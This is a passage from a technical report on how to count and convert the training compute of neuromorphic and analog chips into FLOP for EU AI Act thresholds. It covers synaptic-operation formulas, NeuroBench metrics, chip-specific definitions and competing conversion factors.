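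A conversion is necessary when the chip itself does some of the learning. Many neuromorphic chips can do this with spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that strengthens a connection if its input spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens it if the spike arrives shortly after. The effect fades as the time between the two grows. Each connection can apply the rule using only local information, without a backward pass through the network.

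The standard factor of six therefore does not apply to this kind of learning, because four of the six operations belong to the backward pass. The developer has to count the synaptic operations and neuron updates that produced the spikes, and the weight updates. If a chip runs backpropagation instead, its log must include the backward pass.

The chip's name sometimes shows whether training could have run on it. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) lists TrueNorth, Tianjic and NeuronFlow as chips that need training elsewhere. It lists Loihi, Loihi 2, SpiNNaker, Akida and BrainScaleS as able to train on the device, and reports that Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS support surrogate gradients. But a developer may not have used a chip's support for on-chip learning, so a reviewer also needs the training records. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*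 (2025) gives SpiNNaker as an example of hardware that receives weights trained on conventional machines.

Many experiments use in-the-loop training, which divides the work between two machines. The neuromorphic chip runs the network, a conventional computer calculates the changes to the weights, and the cycle repeats. *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* (2026) describes a version in which the conventional computer does all of the backpropagation. If that computer uses dense operations, its share is about four of the usual six FLOP per parameter, multiplied by the number of time steps, if there are any. That share is already in FLOP, so only the forward pass on the chip needs to be converted.

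There is no agreed record for the largest training run on a neuromorphic chip, but recent published work is very small by the standards of language models. Haag, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks*, trained a single-layer network in the loop on a chip that combines analog and digital circuits. The network was trained to sort inputs into two classes and to solve the Yin-Yang problem, which involves telling which part of a yin-yang symbol a point belongs to. Its accuracy matched that of simulations and gradient-based training. This is a useful result for on-chip learning, but the network is very far from a general-purpose model.

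Hala Point's 800 years to the EU threshold would be longer still if some of its operations did not contribute to training.

### Training on analog arrays

Physical training runs on analog arrays are also small. *Analog Alchemy* (2024) reports training a recurrent spiking network on IBM's HERMES chip, which has two cores, each with a 256 × 256 array of phase-change memory. This memory stores a weight in the physical state of a material. The network was trained on a regression task, in which it learns to produce numerical values, and its performance was competitive with a 32-bit floating-point version. A controller outside the arrays managed the training.

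The two arrays can hold at most 131,072 weights. At six FLOP per weight, one training step would equal about 790,000 FLOP on a conventional machine. At a million steps per second, the chip would take about 400,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Much analog training takes place in simulation, so descriptions of it need careful reading. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) reports training a layer of 64 inputs and 10 outputs to recognise handwritten digits, with accuracy peaking at 97.5%. The paper calls the set-up "hardware-in-the-loop", but the layer ran inside TensorFlow, a conventional machine-learning program, using a mathematical model of the device. Fifteen passes through 60,000 images with 640 weights come to about 3.5 × 10^9 FLOP, excluding the computation needed to simulate the device. The EU threshold is nearly three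 quadrillion times higher.

Larger analog training runs may follow. *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (2025), from IBM Research and the Université de Sherbrooke, describes a memory technology meant for both training and long-term use, with training accuracy close to software's on several datasets. For now, if a developer reports a threshold-sized analog run, a regulator will probably ask for the hardware logs.

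### Learning after deployment

Some neuromorphic devices are designed to keep learning while people use them, and EU law is unclear about whether this learning counts toward training compute. On its own, the phrase "prior to deployment" on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page suggests that the count stops when the model goes into use. However, the recital says what the total "includes" and doesn't expressly exclude later compute.

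The Commission's guidelines suggest that training compute still counts after a model's release. They tell providers whose first estimate is below the threshold to monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's "entire lifecycle", which continues after release. Their general rule is that any compute directly contributing to parameter updates should be included. A provider that keeps training its own released model would be wise to keep counting, and to report the figures before and after deployment separately.

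When a model learns on customers' devices, the guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be important in deciding who is modifying it. If customers control the weights, the one-third test would apply separately to each customer's additional training. If the provider collects the updated weights and merges them into a new version, the guidelines require it to count the compute used to produce the merged weights.

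Suppose a million devices each spend a year learning at a billion synaptic operations per second. At one FLOP per operation, each device performs about 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP, a trivial amount compared with the original training of a large model. Together they perform about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is still well below 10^25, but if the devices' learning were merged, the provider should add the combined figure to its total.

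Separating learning from ordinary use may be difficult. The learning method in *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* combines the two in a single phase, so the same spikes can produce an answer and change the weights. The cautious approach is to count all synaptic operations that occur while learning is switched on. Counting only the weight updates would give a lower figure because it would leave out the activity that determined them.

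## Counting synaptic operations

A developer who has trained a model on a neuromorphic chip can work out the number of synaptic operations from how often each neuron fired and how many connections lead out of it. *SPEAR* (2025), a paper on shrinking spiking networks, gives the total for one input as the sum, over all neurons, of spikes fired times outgoing connections. With the time steps written out:

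SynOps = sum over all neurons k and time steps t of S_k[t] × c_k

S_k[t] is 1 if neuron k fires at step t and 0 otherwise, and c_k is the neuron's number of outgoing connections. If a neuron with 100 outgoing connections fires three times, it adds 300 operations to the count.

One can estimate the number of synaptic operations from average firing rates and connection counts when there is no log of individual spikes. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) does this for DYNAPs, a small research chip. Its 1,024 neurons each fire 100 times a second and connect to 256 neurons, a quarter of the network, so the chip performs 1,024 × 100 × 256, or 26.2 million, synaptic operations per second.

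Averages work here because all the neurons behave alike. Suppose instead that one neuron has 10 connections and fires ten times, while another has 1,000 connections and stays silent. The true count is 100. Multiplying the average number of spikes (5) by the average number of connections (505) and the number of neurons (2) gives 5,050, about fifty times the true count.

*SPEAR* averages the count over a data set, which is suitable for comparing finished networks. A training total has to cover every example in every pass through the data. Multiplying a finished network's average by the number of training examples gives a poor estimate of that total, because firing rates can change as training adjusts the weights.

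### NeuroBench and its three counts

The formula leaves open whether a zero-weight connection counts and how to treat a neuron that sends a number instead of a spike. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) introduced a benchmarking framework that is the field's main attempt to standardize the answers. Its contributors come from universities and from chip makers such as Intel and SynSense. Before it, as Kashif and colleagues point out, makers reported performance in units as different as synaptic operations per second, joules per inference and spikes per neuron.

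NeuroBench has two tracks. The system track measures the speed, energy use and accuracy of real machines. The algorithm track needs no neuromorphic chip, because its software runs the network on an ordinary computer and counts the operations that suitable hardware would need. Synaptic operations belong to the algorithm track, which reports three figures:

- **Dense** operations include every connection, zeros and all.
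- **Effective MACs** leave out zero weights and zero inputs, and cover layers whose inputs can take any value.
- **Effective ACs** leave out the same zeros, but cover layers whose inputs are only −1, 0 or 1, so that the hardware can add or subtract the weight without multiplying.

NeuroBench's documentation page *Synaptic Operations* works through a layer with three inputs and three outputs. The inputs are 0, 1.3 and −1, and three of the nine weights are zero. The dense count is 9. The zero input removes three connections, and two of the remaining six have zero weights, which leaves four effective operations. They are MACs because one of the inputs is 1.3. If that input were 1, they would be ACs.

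The software calculates the effective count by replacing every non-zero weight and input with 1, running the layer again and adding up the outputs. A developer can compute this count even for a network trained on a GPU that performed every operation, including those on zeros, so an effective count on its own is not evidence that any hardware skipped the zeros.

### A spiking network that is both cheaper and more expensive

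One of NeuroBench's tasks is to recognise spoken keywords in one-second recordings. Yik and colleagues tested a conventional network, which processes the whole recording at once, and a spiking network, which processes it in 200 steps of five milliseconds. NeuroBench calls each pass through the network an execution.

| | Conventional network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first 100 words | 97.1% | 93.5% |
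| Effective operations per execution | 7.85 × 10^6 MACs | 3.65 × 10^5 ACs |
| Executions per recording | 1 | 200 |
| Effective operations per recording | 7.85 × 10^6 MACs | 7.3 × 10^7 ACs |
| Dense operations per recording | 2.59 × 10^7 | 6.78 × 10^8 |

The spiking network uses about 21 times fewer operations per execution than the conventional network, but about 9 times more per recording. If a MAC counts as two operations and an AC as one, the spiking network still needs nearly five times as many per recording. It is also less accurate, and the gap widens when the networks learn 100 more words from a few examples each. Over the sessions in which they learned those words, the conventional network averaged 89.3% accuracy and the spiking network averaged 75.3%.

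Yik and colleagues note that small, frequent executions could suit a device that listens continuously. Training compute, however, depends on the count per recording, because the network has to process the whole recording to learn from it. A developer who reported the figure per execution as if it were per training example would understate the total by a factor of 200.

The mistake is easy to make because the paper reports operations per execution, while the NeuroBench code divides the total by the number of samples. The software's demonstration, which uses another set of speech commands, therefore gives a very different impression. The NeuroBench documentation lists 1.75 million effective MACs and 86.5% accuracy for the conventional network, and 3.56 million effective ACs and 84.8% accuracy for the spiking network. If a MAC counts as two operations and an AC as one, the totals are within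 2% of each other.

A reviewer can often tell which kind of figure a report contains by comparing the dense count with the number of weights. In a fully connected network, the two should be roughly equal for one execution, because each execution uses each weight once. The spiking network in the demonstration takes up 583,900 bytes, or about 146,000 values at four bytes each. Its dense count of 29.3 million is 201 times that, so it must cover about 200 time steps. For the keyword network in the paper, the ratio is almost exactly 1. This check doesn't work for convolutional networks, which use each weight many times per execution.

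### Why the share of silent neurons is a poor guide

Papers on spiking networks often report activation sparsity, the share of neuron outputs that are zero. Multiplying the dense operation count by the share of outputs that are not zero can give an estimate of synaptic operations that is far too low, as NeuroBench's results show.

One event-camera task is to find cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers in data from a sensor that records changes in brightness. In the conventional network for this task, 87% of the operations were effective, compared with the roughly 37% one might expect given that 63% of activations were zero. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations before the next set of weights, had made many of the zeros nonzero. The neurons that were often silent also tended to have fewer outgoing connections, so they saved fewer operations.

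The estimate falls even further short for predicting a monkey's finger movements from recordings of its brain. The smaller spiking network has 96 input channels, 50 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, and its activation sparsity is 99.7%. Multiplying its 4,900 dense operations by 0.3% gives about 15. The actual count is 276, nearly twenty times higher, because activation sparsity covers only the network's own neurons, while the synaptic count also includes input spikes from the recording. Each input spike reaches 50 neurons, so on average five or six of the 96 channels must have been active at each step. The sum in the SynOp formula therefore has to include the inputs.

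A network described as spiking can still perform mostly multiply-accumulates (MACs). For the event-camera task, Yik and colleagues built a hybrid with spiking neurons in five of its layers. It performed 3.76 × 10^10 effective MACs and only 5.6 × 10^8 effective accumulates (ACs), about 1.5% of the total. Counting all its operations as additions would roughly halve the converted figure.

Chips do not always skip the operations that the effective count leaves out. *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested BrainChip's AKD1000, SynSense's Speck and Intel's Loihi 2. On convolutional networks, the AKD1000 and Loihi 2 ran no faster as the share of zero weights rose. By default, Loihi 2 stores these networks in a format that keeps the zeros. In a compressed format that drops them, a network for steering a car ran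 more slowly than in the default format until about 70% of its weights were zero, because decoding the compressed weights took longer than fetching the zeros. For an audio network with fully connected layers, the compressed format was faster once about 20% of the weights were zero.

Suppose that half of the weights in the earlier 100 × 100 layer are zero, ten inputs spike, and the chip processes the zero weights anyway. NeuroBench would report 500 effective operations for that step, although the chip performed 1,000. If a rule counts the operations performed, 1,000 is the better figure, but obtaining it requires the chip's own counters or knowledge of how the chip stores its weights.

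Running time cannot replace a count of synaptic operations. On the AKD1000 and Loihi 2, each time step lasts until the slowest core has finished, so two runs with the same number of operations can take different times if one spreads the work less evenly across cores. An estimate based on chip-hours therefore needs measured utilisation.

### What NeuroBench leaves out

Yik and colleagues list three main limitations of the algorithm track. It does not count neuron updates or the computation needed to prepare the data, and it assumes a digital network that advances in time steps. The software also ignores biases, normalisation and pooling (merging neighbouring activations into one).

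Preparing data can take almost as long as classifying it. In NeuroBench's system track, an Arduino microcontroller took 43 milliseconds to turn a one-second recording into features and 45 milliseconds to classify it. For a spiking network, preparation may include converting the sound into spikes. If an ordinary processor does this, the developer can count the work directly in FLOP but would need to log that processor separately. Preparation will be a smaller share of training if the developer converts each recording once and reuses the result.

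The assumption of time steps matters less for digital chips that process events as they arrive. NeuroBench has not defined its measurements for such chips, but one can still count synaptic operations by adding up the number of connections each spike reaches. Operations are harder to count in analog arrays because a single reading involves every connection at once.

NeuroBench's complexity figures describe forward passes and leave out the cost of learning, which is a larger omission for training compute. In the keyword task, for example, Yik and colleagues give one set of counts for two versions of each network, one that learns new words and one that doesn't. *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) partly addresses this by applying NeuroBench's counts to a network that keeps adapting to its user. It also counts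 memory reads and writes, because every weight change requires a write.

Others have criticised operation counts for leaving out memory. Barba Roque and Cruz (2025), in *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables*, reviewed 13 measures of energy use and found that operation counts are easy to obtain but don't reliably predict a chip's energy use. They describe one extension of NeuroBench that assumes three memory reads and one write for each MAC, and two reads and one write for each AC. Leaving out memory is a serious weakness for someone designing a brain implant, but it matters much less for a compute threshold, which doesn't limit energy. Regulators don't count memory traffic for GPUs in practice either.

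### When neuron updates matter

According to NeuroBench's *Neuron Operations Metric*, one update of a leaky neuron takes four operations: two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. More elaborate neurons take more, and the NeuroBench code assigns up to 24 operations to a type called Alpha.

Whether neuron updates add much to the total depends on how many synaptic operations each neuron causes. If each neuron has c outgoing connections and a share p of neurons fires at each step, the average neuron causes p × c synaptic operations per step. If the chip updates every neuron at every step, each neuron also takes four operations per step to update, whether or not it fires.

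| Connections per neuron (c) | Share firing per step (p) | Synaptic operations per neuron per step | Update operations relative to synaptic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 400% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Neuron updates add less than 10% to the count of synaptic operations when p × c, the fraction of neurons firing per step times the average number of synapses per neuron, is above 40. When p × c is below 4, updates require more operations than the synapses do. Hala Point at full capacity averages about 111 synapses per neuron, so with leaky neurons, updates would account for most of the operations whenever fewer than 3.6% of neurons fired per step.

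Neuron updates are large relative to the accumulate count in one NeuroBench baseline and small in another. In the finger-movement network, the 50 hidden neurons need 200 update operations per step. The two output neurons never reset, so they need only two operations each. The total of 204 is 74% of the 276 accumulates that NeuroBench reports. The keyword network has 2,048 neurons in its two main layers, and each needs about 11 additions and multiplications per update. Updating them takes about 22,500 operations per step, or 6% of the network's 365,000 accumulates.

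The 2025 hardware study explains the difference with a simple model. When a layer and its neighbours become wider, synaptic operations grow with the square of the width, while neuron updates grow linearly. Yik and colleagues also saw the effect on Loihi 2, where reducing the synaptic operations on the busiest core shortened each time step until neuron updates became the limit.

A chip could save work by updating only the neurons that receive a spike, but this rarely helps in wide layers. If 10% of possible connections exist and ten inputs fire, a neuron has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of receiving no spike. If 100 inputs fire, the chance is about 0.003%. A rough estimate of the updates is probably sufficient for a model large enough to approach a legal threshold, with thousands of connections per neuron. For a small network, or one whose neurons rarely fire, leaving the updates out of the count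 could miss most of the arithmetic.

### What chip makers mean by a synaptic operation

Chip makers use "synaptic operation" for different amounts of work. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019) notes that the term means a MAC in a conventional network but usually means one spike passing through one synapse in a spiking network, and that several of these spike operations can correspond to one MAC.

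| Chip | One synaptic operation | What a reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| IBM TrueNorth | One spike reaches one neuron through a non-zero connection | The number of spikes and non-zero connections |
| Intel Loihi 2 | The chip fetches a weight, multiplies it by the incoming value and adds the result | Whether the incoming values were spikes or larger numbers |
| SpiNNaker 2 | Whatever the software does when a spike arrives | The program and the instructions it ran |

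The TrueNorth definition comes from *Hyperdimensional Decoding of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which uses it to estimate energy. It is the closest of the three to the SynOp formula, with zero weights left out.

The Loihi 2 definition follows the hardware study by Yik and colleagues, whose test networks on that chip sent graded values as well as zeros. In NeuroBench's terms, an operation on a graded value is a MAC, but with ordinary spikes it amounts to an addition. A total from Loihi 2 therefore doesn't show how many operations needed a multiplication unless the developer also reports what kind of messages the network sent.

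SpiNNaker 2 simulates synapses in software, so it has no fixed synaptic circuit to count. *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* (2020) describes the full machine as having 10 million general-purpose ARM cores on 70,000 chips. Two programs could simulate the same network with the same spikes but run different numbers of instructions. The SynOp formula gives the same count for both, which makes it more useful here than a count of processor instructions.

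Dividing a chip's electricity use by the maker's figure for energy per operation doesn't give a reliable count of synaptic operations, because that figure varies too much with the workload. EDACafe (2019) reports that TrueNorth delivers 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt on a typical network and 400 billion on a very active one, so the same energy use could correspond to totals almost nine times apart. Makers also measure the figure differently. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* explains that some divide the chip's whole power use by its operations, while others first subtract the power it uses when idle. For ODIN, a small chip, the figure is 12.7 picojoules per operation at full speed and 54 at the much slower pace of biological neurons.

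Energy can still serve as a cross-check if the maker breaks down how it is used. *Darwin3* (2023), which describes a large neuromorphic chip, splits total power into idle power, a baseline for the active parts of the chip, the power used per neuron and the power used per synaptic event. A reviewer who knows the first three can subtract them from the total and estimate the number of events from the remainder.

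### NeuroBench since 2025

The NeuroBench reference now lists separate measures for changes in neuron potentials and for the operations behind them, which addresses one of the gaps that Yik and colleagues acknowledged in their paper. Developers have to choose between two versions of the operations measure. According to the documentation, the effective version covers only updates that occur when neurons spike, while the dense version covers every neuron at every step. For a chip that applies the leak at each step, the dense version is the safer choice.

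The software can also export a network to the neuromorphic intermediate representation, a common format for moving networks between simulators and chips. An auditor could then load the developer's network into another tool and repeat the count, but would still need the training data and copies of the weights from several points in training.

Researchers still use and promote NeuroBench. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) mentions its presence at the 2025 International Conference on Neuromorphic Systems and competitions on decoding brain signals in 2024 and 2025. Kashif and colleagues want to build on NeuroBench for regulation. Its definitions are a good starting point, but its benchmark tasks involve small networks, and a regulator would have to add rules for backward passes, weight updates and totals over a whole training run.

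### What a usable count must state

A developer who reports synaptic operations should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the count and convert it:

- the total for the whole training run, with the number of examples, passes through the data and time steps per example
- which parts of training it covers, with forward passes, backward passes and weight updates listed separately
- how many operations were accumulates and how many were MACs, and the number format of the weights
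- whether it includes zero weights and zero inputs, with the dense count alongside
- whether it includes spikes from the input data
- the number of neuron updates, the type of neuron and the operations assumed for each update
- any work left out, such as normalisation, pooling or data preparation, and which machine did it
- whether the figures come from the chip's counters, a simulation or average firing rates, and at what points in training the developer measured them

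## Choosing a conversion factor

A developer converting synaptic operations into FLOP has to decide how many FLOP each operation counts as. The answer depends on what the developer wants to hold constant, which could be the chip's own arithmetic, the arithmetic of a conventional network with the same shape, the energy used, the quality of the finished model, or the work of a biological synapse. Published figures support values from about 0.06 to 100 FLOP per operation.

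### Arithmetic: one addition, one FLOP

The simplest factor counts what the chip did. An accumulate is one addition, so it counts as 1 FLOP, and a MAC counts as 2:

FLOP = accumulates + 2 × MACs + neuron-update operations

Chip designers count operations the same way on conventional hardware. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, count only additions and multiplications and treat each MAC as two operations. In the 100 × 100 layer with ten active inputs, the 1,000 accumulates count as 1,000 FLOP. The total rises to 1,400 if the chip also updates all 100 neurons at four operations each.

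The formula needs its MAC term even for networks that developers describe as purely spiking, because the first layer often receives ordinary numbers, such as pixel brightness, and turns them into spikes. *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026) therefore counts the first layer in MACs and every later layer in accumulates.

A reviewer should also check how each paper defines its units. In *Frequency Matching in Spiking Neural Networks for mmWave Sensing* (2026), "FLOPs" means the number of MACs in a conventional network, so reading the label literally would give half the true FLOP count. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) uses the EMAC, or equivalent multiply-accumulate, which combines synaptic operations and neuron updates. An EMAC total already includes a conversion, so applying another factor without knowing the first would give a meaningless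 result.

A spiking chip does some of its arithmetic only to calculate addresses, which determine where each spike goes. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (Lemaire, Novac and colleagues, 2022) estimates that each spike entering a convolutional layer takes two multiplications to find the first neuron it affects, then about one addition per connection to step through the rest. Including these additions would roughly double the count. The standard formula for GPUs leaves out address calculations, so a converted figure should too.

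The main objection to the arithmetic factor is that two equally capable models can get very different totals. *Eflop* (Narduzzi, Zenke and Liu, 2025) proposes a similar unit, the effective floating-point operation, which leaves out operations on zeros in both spiking and conventional networks. Training networks so that 80% of their weights were zero cut the count by a factor of up to 3.6 for spiking networks and 8.9 for a conventional recurrent design, without reducing accuracy on two speech data sets.

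Compute thresholds have never measured capability, so this is not a serious flaw. A developer who finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the arithmetic on GPUs also reports a third of the FLOP. The same saving seems just as legitimate on a spiking chip, provided the chip really skipped the operations on zeros.

### Dense-equivalent: charge for the silent connections

A dense-equivalent factor charges for every connection in a conventional network of the same shape. *DS-ATGO* (2025), a paper on training spiking networks, gives the usual relationship between the two counts:

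synaptic operations = firing rate × time steps × MACs in the conventional network

Solving for the MACs and counting two operations for each gives:

FLOP = 2 × synaptic operations ÷ (firing rate × time steps)

Firing rates differ between layers, so a developer should apply the formula to each layer and add the results. In the small layer, 10% of inputs fire in a single time step, so 1,000 synaptic operations convert to 20,000 FLOP, or 20 FLOP each. Over ten steps at the same rate, the layer performs 10,000 synaptic operations, but the formula still gives 20,000 FLOP, or 2 FLOP each.

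This treats the ten steps as a single pass through a conventional network, although a GPU simulation would need ten passes. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason for counting one pass. It pairs each spiking network with a conventional counterpart that has the same connections and weight format but sends small whole numbers instead of spikes. A spiking neuron can fire from 0 to T times over T time steps, so the corresponding conventional neuron needs enough bits to represent T + 1 values.

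Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and two inputs, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Over five time steps, the first input spikes four times and the second spikes twice.

- The spiking chip adds 0.4 four times and 0.3 twice, which takes six accumulates. The sum is 2.2, so the neuron fires twice and has 0.2 left over.
- The twin receives the numbers 4 and 2. It calculates 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.2, which takes two MACs, or 4 FLOP, and rounds down to 2.

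The spiking chip matched its counterpart's results but needed more operations, so each accumulate here is equivalent to only two-thirds of a FLOP. Ignoring neuron updates, the dense-equivalent total is lower than the arithmetic total whenever the average connection carries more than two spikes per input.

Yan and colleagues' proof covers neurons that don't leak, that subtract the threshold when they fire, and whose net input in each step is at least zero but below the threshold. Real networks break these conditions, so the team also measured pairs of networks. The table uses their measurements for an image classifier (VGG16 on CIFAR-10) and for a transformer, the design behind modern language models, that classifies sentences as positive or negative (SST-2). In each row, the two networks' accuracy differs by less than half a percentage point.

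| Network | Time steps | Spikes per connection per input | FLOP per accumulate, counting the whole twin | FLOP per accumulate, if the twin skips its zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 3 | 0.16 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Image classifier | 8 | 0.68 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Transformer | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Transformer | 15 | 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The dense-equivalent value of an accumulate therefore varies by a factor of almost 30 across four networks. Much of that variation comes from the twin's zeros. If the twin skips them as the spiking chip does, three of the four values are between 0.8 and 1.5, close to the arithmetic factor of 1. The exception is the 15-step transformer, which does more than twice as much arithmetic as its twin would without skipping. *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?* also treats time steps as the counterpart of a conventional network's bit width, and proposes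 estimating energy from a "Bit Budget" instead of synaptic operations.

Whether one pass is the right comparison also depends on what the time steps contain. Lemaire and colleagues showed their image network the same picture in each of four steps, but a conventional network would process it once. They split each sound recording into two halves and gave the network one half per step. A conventional network would have to process both halves, so the dense count should include both steps.

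For a whole training run, the dense-equivalent total is usually 6 × parameters × training tokens. A regulator can check this total without an event log, but it includes operations that the hardware never performed. It also doesn't suit a model that learned through a local rule, without a backward pass.

### Energy: 0.9 and 4.6 picojoules

An energy factor converts a spiking run into the number of conventional operations that would use the same energy. *Training Spiking Deep Networks for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2016) estimated efficiency similarly, using one energy value for each synaptic event and another for each neuron update. Papers now commonly use two constants from a 2014 paper by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz: 0.9 picojoules (pJ) for an accumulate and 4.6 pJ for a MAC. Both are for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic on 45-nanometre chips.

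FLOP = 2 × energy used ÷ energy per MAC

An accumulate then counts as 2 × 0.9 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.39 FLOP. *DS-ATGO* compares the estimated energy use of conventional and spiking versions of an image classifier. The conventional network needs 2.29 billion MACs per image, or 10.51 millijoules at 4.6 pJ each. The spiking version needs 0.65 millijoules, about 16 times less. An energy factor would convert that to about 280 million FLOP, compared with 4.6 billion for the conventional network.

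The result depends on the number format. For 32-bit integers on the same 45-nanometre technology, Lemaire and colleagues use 0.1 pJ for an addition and 3.1 pJ for a multiplication. An accumulate would then be worth 0.06 FLOP, a sixth of the floating-point value. Both pairs of constants are published, so a developer could cut its total to a sixth by choosing the integer pair.

These constants also cover only the arithmetic. *GC-LIF* (2026), which uses the 45-nanometre figures, says its estimate omits all memory traffic, control and addressing, the overhead of skipping zeros, and the power a chip draws regardless of activity. It calls the result an optimistic bound for the spiking side. *Frequency Matching in Spiking Neural Networks for mmWave Sensing* likewise describes the method as a tool for relative comparisons, not a model of a real chip's power use.

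### What happens when memory is included

Lemaire and colleagues added memory and addressing to the estimate and compared spiking and conventional networks on three tasks. For the image network, the synaptic arithmetic alone took about 535 times less energy in the spiking version. With everything included, the spiking version used only about eight times less energy, because memory accounted for more than 99% of its total. Across all three tasks, the spiking networks used six to eight times less energy.

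That is still a large saving, but the conditions favoured the spiking networks. They ran for only two to five time steps, and each connection carried an average of 0.08 to 0.14 spikes per input. The conventional networks had no local cache, so they repeatedly fetched values from a larger memory instead of reusing them locally.

The advantage disappears when networks fire more often. Lemaire and colleagues cite a calculation by Davidson and Furber that puts the limit at 1.72 spikes. Dampfhoffer and colleagues compared spiking designs with efficient conventional ones in *Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?* and found a limit of 0.15 to 1.38 spikes per synapse per input, depending on the conventional design. Yan and colleagues give their limits as the share of time steps in which an input fires. Multiplying that share by the number of steps puts them on the same scale:

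| Study | Time steps | Highest firing rate per step | Highest number of spikes per connection per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 1 | 29.7% | 0.30 |
| Yan and colleagues | 3 | 8.2% | 0.25 |
| Yan and colleagues | 5 | 5.7% | 0.29 |
| *Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?* | – | – | 0.15–1.38 |
| Davidson and Furber | – | – | 1.72 |

The studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Lemaire and colleagues' networks were below even the strictest limit in the table, so the energy savings they found are compatible with the less favorable results elsewhere. A spiking network that sends more than about 0.3 spikes through each connection will probably use more energy than a well-designed, equivalent conventional network.

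Yan and colleagues' limits depend mostly on the energy needed to move data. They assume that sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 pJ, based on figures for Intel's first Loihi chip, while an addition takes about 0.05 pJ. Moving ordinary data in a steady stream takes only 0.25 pJ per bit, because the stream doesn't have to carry routing information as each spike does. Raising or lowering the data-movement energies by 50% shifts the five-step limit between 3.4% and 10.8%. Changing the arithmetic energy by the same proportion barely affects it.

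They tested this on 12 versions of the image classifier. When moving a bit sent as a spike took the same energy as moving a bit in a stream, the spiking network used less energy in all 12. When the spike took four times as much, the spiking network used less in 11, and at the assumed twelvefold difference, it used less in only one. Hardware that moves spikes with less energy could therefore restore much of the advantage. A code in which each active input fires only once could do so too, as the spiking network then used less energy in seven of the 12 versions.

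Larger language models look less promising. With three time steps, the transformer used 1.5 times as much energy as its twin, and with 15 it used 3.8 times as much. A spiking version of Llama-2 7B, the 7-billion-parameter language model, also used 3.8 times as much with 15 steps. These figures are modelled estimates of the energy used to run trained networks, but they concern the kind of model most likely to approach a compute threshold.

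Newer papers still count the energy of arithmetic and memory separately. For each synaptic operation, *SpikeQ* (2026) counts the energy of an addition, reading a weight and sending a spike, then adds the energy of updating neurons. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) assumes that each multiplication in a conventional network needs three memory reads and one write. At Lemaire and colleagues' figure of 10 pJ per access to a small memory, those four accesses use 40 pJ, more than ten times the energy of the arithmetic.

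Including data movement can reverse the effect of an energy factor. With the 45-nanometre constants alone, one accumulate was worth 0.39 FLOP. Yan and colleagues' energy ratios, which include data movement, would make it worth between 1.7 FLOP for the transformer with 15 steps and 12 FLOP for the image classifier with three, among the networks in the earlier table and measured against the twin's dense count.

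### Why efficient chips would get a lower count

Even a perfect energy measurement would be a poor basis for a compute threshold. If a developer moves a training run to a newer chip that uses half the energy per operation, the converted total falls by half, even though the spikes, weight changes and finished model are the same. With a fixed reference of 4.6 pJ per MAC, an accumulate that uses 0.05 pJ, the figure from Yan and colleagues, would count as 0.02 FLOP, about one-sixteenth of its value at 0.9 pJ. Part of that difference comes from the number format and part from newer 22-nanometre technology.

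Regulators count a FLOP on an efficient new GPU the same as one on an old GPU that needed several times the electricity. An energy-based factor would therefore apply different rules to neuromorphic chips and GPUs, and would let developers of powerful models lower their count by buying better hardware. Updating the reference each year would reduce the problem, but a training run's total would then depend on when someone converted it.

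### Equal performance: charge for a model that is just as good

An equal-performance factor is based on the model's performance rather than the chip's operations. The developer finds a conventional model that performs as well as the spiking one and reports the compute needed to train it. This method best fits the purpose of a threshold, since regulators care about compute mainly because it helps predict what a model can do.

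The equal-performance factor can differ greatly from the dense-equivalent factor. Lemaire and colleagues' spiking image network reached 88.4% accuracy, while a conventional network of the same shape reached 95.1%. A dense-equivalent count would count the compute for the conventional network that reached 95.1%, while an equal-performance count would use a smaller or less thoroughly trained one that reached 88.4%. On another task, telling cars from background, the spiking network scored 93.5% and its counterpart 93.4%, so the two factors would be nearly equal.

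This method is extremely sensitive to differences in performance. Under the scaling law from the first section, with its exponent of −0.05, compute varies with loss raised to the power of −20. If the conventional model's loss is 1% too low, the estimate will be about 22% too high. If the loss is 5% too low, the estimate will be almost three times the correct value. To stay within the European Commission's 30% margin, a developer would have to match the losses to within about 1.3% on the same test data and know the scaling law precisely.

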